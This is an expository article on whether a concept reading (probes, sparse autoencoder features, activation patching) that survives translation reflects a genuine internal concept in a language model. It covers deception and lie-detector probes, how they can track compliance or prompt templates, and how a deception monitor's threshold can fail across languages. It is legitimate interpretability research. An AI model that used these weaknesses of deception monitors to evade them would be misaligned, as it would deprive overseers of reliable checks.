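# Cross-lingual invariance as a criterion for genuine internal concepts in language models

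## How concepts are read from a model, and why researchers test them in several languages

Researchers look for cross-lingual invariance when they try to find out what a language model represents internally. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To make its prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A claim that some of them represent a named concept, such as negation or deception, is called a *reading*. A reading is invariant across languages if it stays the same when someone replaces a text with its translation.

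Readings of a model's concepts are hard to check because nobody has an independent list of the concepts inside it. One check is to translate the text and see whether the reading stays the same. If it does, researchers often treat that as good evidence that they have found a genuine concept. Whether this is justified depends partly on how they obtained the reading.

### Activations and layers

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a correction to a token's list, using the lists for that token and for all the tokens before it, and adds the correction on. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, give the step in a form equivalent to

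$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell-1} + c_\ell(h_{1,\ell-1}, \dots, h_{t,\ell-1})$$

where $h_{t,\ell}$ is the list for token number $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $c_\ell$ is the correction that layer $\ell$ computes. The list of numbers at one layer for one piece of text is an *activation*. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is a list of a few thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of it. Most readings are claims that a particular direction represents a particular concept, such as truth or the Golden Gate Bridge.

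### Three tools

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. To build one for truth, a researcher collects short statements, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false, runs each through the model, and saves the activation $h$ at its final token in one layer. Fitting the probe then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also sorts statements outside its training data, truth is readable at that layer. A deception probe works the same way, with honest and dishonest answers as the two classes. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

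Probes find only what someone has labelled in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It splits each activation $x$ into a weighted sum of directions,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the amount of it in $x$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large amounts, so nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given token. Each direction is a *feature*, and it fires when its amount rises above zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token. One of them fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

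Nobody can inspect 34 million features by hand, so researchers use another language model to label them. They show it the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and it writes a short description. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examines such labels for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. For one feature, Claude Sonnet wrote "Olympic athletes" and Google's Gemini Flash Lite wrote "Olympic athletes and comebacks". Someone auditing a model for deception would search a directory of these labels for "deception" and then monitor the matching features.

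*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another to see how the output changes. Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, a prompt asking it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. In a separate run, they asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the book run into the lemon run, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs of prompts. When they copied it at any layer up to 11, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". Copying it at layers 12 to 16 made the model produce "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and copying it at later layers produced "libro", the Italian for "book". The activation at that position apparently carries the language of the answer several layers before it carries the concept.

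Patching changes the model's computation, whereas a probe or an SAE only describes it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain the consequences in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, because the layer may encode something else that accompanies refusal. A successful intervention provides stronger evidence, since it shows that changing the activation changes refusals under the conditions tested, but it does not identify *the* refusal mechanism.

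### Why success in one language is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on English conversations, and the dishonest ones contain words like "secret" and "pretend" more often. Activations carry information about words as well as about anything deeper, so the probe can score well by detecting those words rather than deception. Testing it on held-out English examples from the same collection will not reveal the mistake, because the same words appear there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work on this problem from 2019.

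Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the accuracy of several well-known probes the text alone could explain. The test was to train a second classifier only on counts of short runs of letters and words. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations had published accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and the text-only classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes, so they cannot show whether the model has an internal representation of its user.

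Truth probes did better. Garg examined probes that were trained on comparisons of the sizes of numbers and tested on the English meanings of Spanish words. The probes still scored 0.97 after this change of subject removed the verbal cues, while the text-only classifier fell to 0.49, which is chance.

Even a probe that doesn't depend on particular words can track the wrong concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) re-examined eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. In several of the training sets, the instruction revealed the label, because honest examples followed a request for honesty and dishonest ones followed a request to deceive. The researchers therefore built a test that separated truth from obedience. They asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then compared the activations for "(13)", which is correct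 but disobedient, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe but one scored below chance, many of them far below, so they were tracking something closer to compliance than to truth. The exception was a probe that its designers had deliberately inverted. The researchers then added English training examples in which the model was instructed to give the false answer, and the new probe passed without any translated examples.

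SAE features have the same weakness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait", into passages with no reasoning. This made between 45% and 90% of the candidate features fire, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They therefore require a genuine reasoning feature to stay stable under rewording that preserves the text's logical content.

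Translation is a useful test of whether a feature represents a concept rather than particular wording. It is about the most thorough rewording available, since it replaces nearly every word, often the grammar and sometimes the alphabet, and professional translators have already produced many parallel texts. Templeton and colleagues used it when they could not find a rigorous way to measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. As a "basic check", they ran the opening sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active each time. A famous name is an easy case, however, because the Greek and Japanese articles spell out the English name in their own scripts. They also list being multilingual among the signs that their features are abstract. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality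 in Language Models* (2026) tests English-trained probes for grammatical correctness on sentences in six other languages, including Swedish and Japanese, with the stated aim of learning whether what the probes detect is specific to English.

Nyoma (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Rift*, a small single-author study of deception. Nyoma trained a probe on English lies about capital cities, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUC was 1.000 in all four. Lie prompts are longer than honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to equal length, and the AUC stayed the same. Nyoma concludes that the signal is about deception. But in a companion experiment, which tested the probe across topics, Nyoma notes that every lie prompt used the same role-play template and that the probe may have learned to recognise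 the template. Translating the prompts preserves the role-play, so testing in other languages does not rule this out. When Nyoma trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, the average AUC within a model family was 0.873, so something besides the template does carry over, though less cleanly than the perfect scores suggest.

### The inference in steps

The reasoning behind these tests is rarely set out in full. It runs roughly as follows.

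1. Translation changes the words of a text and keeps its meaning.
2. The reading survives translation.
3. So the reading tracks meaning.
4. So the reading tracks the concept that its label names.

The move to line 3 is an argument by elimination. Translation changes the words but the reading remains, so the reading must depend on what is left, which the argument assumes is only meaning. The move to line 4 needs separate support, because a sentence's meaning includes more than the named concept. A sentence in which someone lies about the capital of France is also about a city, answers a question, and may be part of a game. A reading could track any of these in every language and have nothing to do with deception. Papers that go straight from a good score in Chinese to a conclusion about the named concept take both steps at once.

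Two objections bear on the argument, at different points.

Shallow features such as a text's length, its topic and the names in it can correlate with a concept in the test data and also survive translation. If so, invariance across languages doesn't guarantee a correct reading, and the steps to lines 3 and 4 fail.

Translation equivalents, the words or sentences that dictionaries and translators pair, may differ in meaning, so an accurate reading should sometimes change with the language. If so, a correct reading need not be invariant across languages, and line 1 is false as a general premise.

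The objection that languages may express different concepts matters most when researchers count a change across languages as a failure. Experiments in this field tend to score results as if concepts were the same across languages. Dumas and colleagues, for example, accept "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" alike when they check whether a model has produced the French for the concept SHOP. This is sensible for scoring a translation, but French speakers do not use the three words interchangeably, and counting them all as SHOP cannot show whether the model does.

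### Three claims that run together

A researcher who says "The model has a language-independent concept of deception, and this is it" is making three claims: that the model has a concept of deception, that the concept is independent of language, and that the researcher has correctly identified it. Each claim can be true while the next is false.

One claim is that the model has *some* shared representation, so that the same content in different languages produces partly the same internal state. Karne tested this with English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which differ in script, language and wording. On average, a sentence and its paraphrase shared 39% of the features that fired on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. This result measures overlap across whole populations of features and doesn't single out any particular feature.

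Researchers may also claim that a particular probe direction or SAE feature is the shared representation, or a working part of it. Interventions test this claim more directly than scores do. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, took a direction from pairs of English sentences and used it to add or remove negation while models translated from French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Nyoma's deception direction failed a comparable test. Adding it to the activations during honest answers never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it during lies never made the model answer truthfully. The direction separates lies from honest answers very well, but there is no evidence that the model uses it.

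The last claim is that *the label is correct*. A successful intervention does not establish this either, because a direction that controls negated sentences might represent the word "not" or the reversal of meaning. Nguyen and colleagues report 44 cases in which the models had translated a Chinese negative with an opposite or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction still reversed the meaning in 68.2% of them, which is some evidence that "negation word" would be too narrow a label. The usual evidence for automatic labels is weaker because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, it shows only that the description predicts when the feature fires on new text.

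Karne's study found that a feature can have a label describing content and still fail to fire when that content appears in another language or script. Karne selected features that had such labels and fired on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence, then counted how often they failed to fire on the same content in other forms. At layer 53 they missed 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. That gap is an upper bound, since the selection favoured English and Russian. Serbian also has two alphabets that convert into each other letter by letter, and the features missed 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Slight differences between the concepts that English and Serbian words carry might explain some of the gap between the languages, but they can't explain the gap between the scripts, because the words are identical.

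## Four things that can stay the same across languages

When researchers report that a reading is invariant across languages, they may have measured any of four things: whether the model's representations of a set of sentences have a similar overall arrangement in two languages, whether the same SAE features fire on a sentence and its translation, whether a probe trained in one language works in another, or whether swapping activations between languages leaves the model's output undisturbed. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a result on one is not enough to establish a conclusion about another.

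### The parts of an activation

Take a list of concepts, each expressed in several languages, and let $a_{c,L}$ be the activation for concept $c$ in language $L$. Every such table of activations splits exactly into four parts:

$$a_{c,L} = m + u_c + v_L + r_{c,L}$$

The *grand mean* $m$ is the average of all activations. The *concept part* $u_c$ is the average for concept $c$ over all languages, minus $m$. The *language part* $v_L$ is the average for language $L$ over all concepts, minus $m$. The *remainder* $r_{c,L}$ is whatever is left, and it sums to zero both over languages and over concepts.

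Any numbers, even random ones, can be split this way, because the remainder absorbs whatever the other parts miss. Splitting activations this way is therefore not evidence that a model has language-neutral concepts. The sizes of the parts are more informative, and the remainder can be large. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) found that the remainder accounted for 29.6% of the variance for single words in a translation model.

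A small example shows what the remainder can contain. English has separate words for the hand and the arm, while Russian commonly uses one word, "ruka", for both. Suppose that a model's activations had only two numbers, the first depending on the body part and the second on the language:

| Concept and word | Activation | $m$ | $u_c$ | $v_L$ | $r_{c,L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAND, English "hand" | (12, 1) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
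| HAND, Russian "ruka" | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| ARM, English "arm" | (8, 1) | (10, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| ARM, Russian "ruka" | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the first number, the English words are 4 apart and the Russian words are 0 apart. This is a real difference in meaning, because English distinguishes between hand and arm and Russian doesn't. The concept parts put HAND and ARM 2 apart, which is wrong for both languages. Only the remainder contains the difference between the two languages.

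Averaging each concept over the two languages gives (11, 0) for HAND and (9, 0) for ARM. This removes the language part, as intended, but it also removes the remainder. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this kind of averaging to real features, combining those that fire on English, French and Chinese versions of a text to isolate "a purer semantic representation". This is sensible if the versions mean the same thing and the rest is noise, but if they differ in meaning, averaging removes that difference too, and the loss can't be detected from the result.

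Much of the remainder is probably noise. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) similarly splits language models' activations for words by word and grammatical class, and attributes 56% to 72% of the variation to the particular context in which a word appeared. An experiment needs several sentences per concept in each language to separate such context effects from differences in meaning.

There is also evidence that language can shift particular concepts systematically. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models that learned English alongside different second languages. The study aligned each pair of models on 3,000 common English words, then placed 1,000 other English concepts on 50 fixed contrasts, such as red against white for "wedding dress". The same concept could move toward opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. These differences are between separately trained models, so they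 don't measure the remainder inside one multilingual model, but they make it harder to dismiss that remainder as noise.

### Similar overall geometry

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) measures whether two sets of activations have the same overall shape. A researcher runs $n$ sentences and their translations through a model and stacks the activations into two tables, $X$ for one language and $Y$ for the other, with one row per sentence. After subtracting the average from each column,

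$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent way to compute it that is easier to picture. For each language, make a table of how similar every sentence is to every other sentence. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if the sentences that lie close together in English also lie close together in French, in the same proportions throughout.

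Subtracting the column averages removes the grand mean and the language part, so a constant shift between languages does not lower CKA. Rotation doesn't lower it either. If the French activations were the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, every distance between sentences would be unchanged and CKA would be 1, but a probe direction found in English could be useless in French. A high CKA therefore cannot show that any particular direction represents the same thing in both languages.

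Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested how well CKA and three other measures track cross-lingual transfer. They scored 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, on sharing between ten languages. They then trained each model further on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it on the same tasks in other languages. A model's cross-lingual transfer score is its average result in those other languages.

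CKA had almost no rank correlation with transfer (0.14). The correlation was 0.90 for *interlingual local overlap* (ILO), which measures how much tokens from different languages mix in the same neighbourhoods. It was 0.84 for a measure that correlates each number in the activation separately across translations, and 0.52 for one based on how often a statistical model assigns a token to the wrong language. The table gives some of the scores.

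| Model | CKA | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

OPT's training text was predominantly English, while Qwen3's covered 119 languages and dialects. CKA puts them only 0.05 apart.

### Why unrelated activations look alike

Holmström and colleagues trace the disagreement between the measures to *anisotropy*, the tendency of activations to lie within a narrow cone. The hand and arm example has this property because the grand mean (10, 0) is much larger than anything added to it. The cosine between "hand" at (12, 1) and "arm" at (8, 1) is 0.999, although they differ as much as any two words in the example. Subtracting the grand mean lowers it to −0.6. The effect is about as strong in real models. The average cosine between random pairs of activations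 was 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, so a cosine of 0.99 between a word and its translation would not be evidence of a shared representation.

Anisotropy also means that a few directions can dominate the variation. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, two directions out of 4,096 held at least 98% of it. A measure that keeps only the dominant directions can miss information in the others. In the middle layers of several models, a classifier restricted to the dominant directions identified a text's language no better than chance, while one restricted to the discarded directions was 96% to 99% accurate. A classifier using the whole activation was at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model, so even the models that share most between languages still encode a text's language.

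The cone is not a full explanation of OPT's high CKA, however. Holmström and colleagues say that the shared direction inflates the score, but they compute CKA after subtracting each column's average, and that removes any offset common to all the sentences. Chance is a likelier cause. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that measures of this kind give positive scores to completely unrelated data, and that these chance scores grow with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) refines this: the number that matters is the effective dimension $D$, meaning roughly how many directions the variation spreads over. For normally distributed data with the same $D$ in both languages, the chance score works out at about

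$$\frac{D}{n+D}$$

With the 1,012 sentences that Holmström and colleagues used, unrelated data would have a CKA of 0.20 if the effective dimension were 250, and 0.80 if it were the full 4,096. The variation in OPT-6.7B is spread over thousands of directions, while Qwen3-8B's is concentrated in two, so chance probably contributes more to OPT's CKA of 0.58 than to Qwen's 0.63.

For any similarity measure, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the sentences in one language so that they no longer match their translations, recomputing the score many times, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores. When they did this for comparisons between language models and vision models, most of the apparent convergence on CKA-like measures disappeared, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. The chance level for this agreement is also much lower. For the $k$ nearest neighbours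 among $n$ items it is $k/(n-1)$, or 0.005 for five neighbours among 1,012 sentences.

ILO is also a neighbourhood measure, but it doesn't compare translations. Holmström and colleagues pooled 10,000 tokens from each of the ten languages and found every token's five nearest neighbours. A language's *bridge score* $B$ is the share of its tokens whose five neighbours include at least three other languages. Its *reachability score* $R$ is the share of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one of its tokens. The language's ILO is $2BR/(B+R)$, and the model's score at a layer is the average over languages. Commas from several languages would raise ILO if they lay close together, just as words for the same concept would. ILO can show that languages mix, and this mixing correlates with transfer, but a high ILO doesn't show that any concept is the same in two languages.

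The correlation of 0.90 also doesn't prove that mixing causes transfer. It is the only one of the four that remained significant when the researchers compared models within families, and it fell to 0.78 when they left out OPT. A more controlled experiment by von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, counts against a simple causal explanation. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each and varied only the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. They measured alignment by how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its true translation, in both directions. The English–German model first reached 90% at layer 11 with a tokenizer built for five languages, and at layer 13 with one built for 419. But the benefit of training on a second language barely changed. Averaged over language pairs, it was within half a percentage point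 of the overall mean for every tokenizer. Von Rad and colleagues measured that benefit as lower prediction error during training, not as success on tasks, so the two studies don't contradict each other directly.

### The same features active

For SAE features, the natural measure is how far two sets of active features overlap. If $A$ is the set that fires on a sentence and $B$ the set that fires on its translation, their *Jaccard overlap* is

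$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If 100 features fire on each sentence and 50 of them are the same, $J$ is 50/150, or one third. The measure ignores how strongly a feature fires, so two sentences can have a perfect overlap and very different activations.

Feature overlap also needs a baseline, because some features fire on almost everything. Karne's figure of 39%, for the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings, is an average Jaccard overlap, and it is hard to interpret without the random baseline of 13%. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, give a more extreme case. They had five small models solve school maths problems in six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese). Their SAEs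 allowed at most 128 features to fire at each position, and they counted how many of the 128 were active in both of two languages. The overlap was 4% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In two Qwen3 models it rose from between 11% and 16% in the earliest layers they examined to more than half in the last. In Gemma-3-4B it was 87% to 96%, but this is not strong evidence of language-neutral reasoning, because Gemma's features overlap by about 90% whichever problem it is solving, so most of what its languages share is not about the problem.

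Overlap among all active features describes the features as a group. To study a single concept, a researcher has to count only the features for that concept. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does this for toxicity by selecting the features that best detect toxic text in each language separately, then comparing the lists. The lists overlapped most in the middle layers, and the amount of overlap varied between pairs of languages. Features found in English still detected toxicity in other languages, so features can be useful in two languages even when the lists for those languages differ.

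### A probe that works in another language

Probe transfer tests a specific direction. A researcher fits the weights $w_A$ on labelled examples in language $A$ and applies them unchanged to examples in language $B$. The score is again the AUC,

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{A\to B} = P\left(w_A\cdot h_B^{+} > w_A\cdot h_B^{-}\right)$$

with ties counting half, where $h_B^{+}$ and $h_B^{-}$ are activations for random positive and negative examples in language $B$. Unlike CKA, this score falls if the languages use different directions for the same distinction.

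In the hand and arm example, a probe that reads the first number and subtracts 10 gives "hand" a score of 2 and "arm" a score of −2. It gives "ruka" a score of 0 both times, so its AUC in Russian is 0.5, which is chance. The probe has learned something specific to English, as the usual interpretation would say, but discarding it as superficial would be a mistake because it has learned the meaning of the English words.

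A probe can also have a good AUC in another language and still fail in practice. The language part adds the same amount, $w_A\cdot v_B$, to every score in language $B$. This doesn't change the ranking, but it shifts all the scores relative to the probe's threshold. A deception monitor with a threshold set on English could in principle flag every French conversation, or none, and still have an AUC of 1. Anyone who wants to use a probe in another language also needs to report its accuracy at a fixed threshold.

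*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tests whether probes for grammaticality trained on English also work in other languages. The probes learned to tell 50,000 English sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They were then tested on separate collections of good and bad sentences in each language. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 in Swedish, 0.73 in Dutch, 0.70 in Italian and Japanese, 0.67 in Chinese and 0.65 in Russian. The probability the model gave to each sentence was a worse guide in every language, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.66. On the three English collections, the probe scored roughly 0.69 to 0.80, lower than in Swedish. This is probably because the collections contain different kinds of errors, and differences of this size between languages may come from the tests.

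Transfer also depended on the direction. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the English probe scored 0.57 to 0.68 in the other languages. Probes trained in one of those languages and tested in another scored 0.49 to 0.60, in several cases no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that English dominates the model's internal representations. This may be right, but the English probe was also trained on artificially damaged sentences, while the others were trained on the test collections for their own languages. A fair comparison would require sentences damaged in the same way in every language.

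### Swapping activations between languages

A model might use the same features in two languages without those features having the same effect in both. To test this, Bogdanov and Huang swapped feature values between languages while the model was running, for example from English into French. They kept only problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, between 60 and 202 depending on the model, and recorded the activations as it worked through each solution.

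1. Take the activations from the French and English solutions to the same problem, at the same distance from the end of the reasoning.
2. Pass both through the SAE and find the set $S$ of features active in both.
3. In the French list, replace the amounts of the features in $S$ with the English amounts, and leave the other features alone.
4. Turn the altered list back into an activation, adding whatever part of the original French activation the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
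5. Put the result into the French run, let the remaining layers compute, and compare the probabilities for the next token with those from the undisturbed run.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ before and after the swap. It is zero if the swap changes nothing. Since swapping more features would tend to cause more disruption, Bogdanov and Huang divide by the number swapped:

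$$\text{disruption per feature} = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{cross}} - \overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{same}}}{\overline{|S|}}$$

A low value means the features are interchangeable. The term $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{same}}$ comes from swaps within one language, but these swaps replace a solution's values with themselves, so the term is zero by construction. It checks the software but is not a real control.

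Two other controls are more useful. Features that have no influence on the output are trivially interchangeable. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the donor's values among the shared features. They also took values from a different problem, to test whether the swap preserved anything specific to the problem. They ran each control 14 times, with two SAEs at each of seven layers. Swapping values between languages on the same problem was less disruptive than shuffling them in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and less disruptive than using values from a different problem in 12. Some margins were small, though. At layer 24 of Qwen3-1.7B, with the SAE that did better there, disruption per feature was 0.0026 for the same problem, 0.0032 for a different problem and 0.0064 for shuffled values. The values evidently matter to the output, but the swap is harmless mostly for reasons that have little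 to do with which problem the model is solving.

Each layer had two SAEs, an ordinary one and an invariant one, whose training also rewarded similar features for the same problem in any language. The invariant SAE raised CKA between languages at nearly every layer of every model, but its effect on disruption per feature varied. In both Qwen models, it reduced disruption at all 25 layers tested. In Gemma, it raised CKA by 0.25 to 0.41 but reduced disruption at none of 16 layers. At layer 25 of Gemma, swapping changed the most likely next token 18% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 52% with the invariant one. Llama had the largest gains in CKA, up to 0.67, but disruption fell at only 7 of 17 layers. In Phi-3-mini, it fell at 7 of 20.

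The language models were the same in both conditions and only the SAE changed, so the rise in CKA came from the SAE. Researchers can therefore increase agreement between languages by training the SAE for it, and the Gemma result shows that the extra agreement need not correspond to anything the model treats as interchangeable.

Even the Qwen result is narrower than "shared reasoning". Bogdanov and Huang found that many of the most consistently shared features fire on the full stop after a final answer, or on the verb that introduces it. These features are useful for marking where an answer is in any language, but they don't represent the arithmetic. Bogdanov and Huang also repeated the swaps at six layers after rescaling the activations. Their conclusion about which SAE was better stayed the same at both Qwen layers but reversed at three of the four Llama and Phi layers.

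Interchangeability can also be a matter of degree. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), interventions on sentence structure learned in one language carry over to others, though how well depends on how similar the languages' grammars are. Patching between translation prompts, as in the experiment with "book" and "lemon", is a stricter test than checking that the output doesn't change, because it requires a specific new word to appear.

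### Which sense a claim needs

Similar geometry or overlapping features are enough to support the claim that a model shares *something* between languages, provided that the score is higher than mismatched sentences would give. This is a weak claim, and there is good evidence for it.

The argument that agreement between languages supports a particular reading concerns one direction or feature, so it needs a probe that transfers or a named feature that fires on the same content in both languages. CKA can't substitute for either because it ignores rotation. A claim that the model *uses* the concept in the same way in several languages needs an intervention, with controls showing that the swapped values matter and that they contain something specific to the concept.

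The objection about shallow features applies to all four measurements, because none of them shows that the label is right. A probe for sentence length could transfer perfectly across languages, and features that mark the end of an answer can be interchangeable between them.

A score for a whole collection is too coarse to test the objection that languages express different concepts, because the objection concerns individual words and sentences. If the Russian word "ruka" were the only mismatch among a thousand translation pairs, CKA would barely change. A researcher would have to examine the remainder for that concept across enough contexts to separate meaning from noise, and would need independent evidence of what "ruka" means.

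## Why agreement between languages might count as evidence

Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on English and finds that it also separates lies from honest answers in Finnish, Korean, Swahili, Arabic and Chinese. These languages share few words with English, and their grammars and scripts differ widely. A probe that depended on the English word "secret" would need a separate coincidence to work in each of them. A simpler explanation is that the probe tracks something the lies have in common.

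Arguments of this form are common in science. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin defended the existence of atoms by showing that more than a dozen methods, from watching particles jiggle in water to measuring radioactive decay, gave roughly the same value for the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt set out the general principle that we have more reason to believe in something if we can detect it in several independent ways, because independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Wimsatt also described *pseudo-robustness*, in which methods agree only because they share an assumption. His example was a group of mathematical models in evolutionary biology that all showed weak natural selection between groups of organisms, but shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this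 conclusion.

### The argument in numbers

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often correct readings pass the tests than wrong ones do. The *likelihood ratio* measures this:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the reading is correct})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the reading is wrong})}$$

Multiplying the earlier odds that the reading is correct by this ratio gives the new odds.

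In a hypothetical example, a correct reading passes the test in any one language with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, so a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply, and passes in five languages give $3^5 = 243$. A researcher who expected one reading in ten to be correct would start with odds of 1 to 9 and end with odds of 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

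Independence means here that wrong readings that pass in Finnish are no more likely than other wrong readings to pass in Korean. This is false if some wrong readings rest on a cue that survives translation, such as the length of the text. Let $s$ be the probability that a wrong reading rests on such a cue, and suppose that it then passes as often as a correct reading does. After $n$ passes in $n$ languages,

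$$\mathrm{LR}_n = \frac{0.9^n}{s \cdot 0.9^n + (1-s) \cdot 0.3^n} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/3^n}$$

As $n$ grows, the second term in the denominator vanishes and the ratio approaches $1/s$, which it can never exceed.

| Languages passed | $s = 0$ | $s = 0.01$ | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 71 | 9.6 | 1.99 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 100 | 10 | 2.00 |

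If there is an even chance that a wrong reading rests on a cue that survives translation, five passes multiply the odds that the reading is right by about 2 instead of 243. The same researcher would end up 18% confident instead of 96%. Adding fifteen more languages would make almost no difference, because the first few passes eliminate readings that depend on the wording of one language, and nearly all the wrong readings that remain rest on cues that survive translation.

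Even a 1% chance of a shared cue reduces the value of five passes by more than two thirds. Once a reading has passed in two or three very different languages, looking for such a cue is therefore usually more informative than testing another language.

### Serbian in two scripts

These numbers are based on the assumption that a correct reading passes equally often in every language. Karne's study suggests that it doesn't. The study is also the most careful measurement of how stable SAE features are when the form of a text changes.

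Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professionally translated news, children's and travel texts, and used each in English, Russian, and Serbian in both its alphabets. Claude paraphrased every sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. By choosing which texts to compare, Karne could change some properties and hold others fixed. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the sets of active features, over all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B.

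| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the content | 0.13 |

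*One Language, Two Scripts* reports that in Gemma models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, changing a sentence's script alters the features less than rewording it does, and that the effect of script shrinks as models grow. The models split the two scripts into entirely different tokens, so shared tokens can't explain the overlap in features. These results are good evidence that many features don't depend on how the text is spelled.

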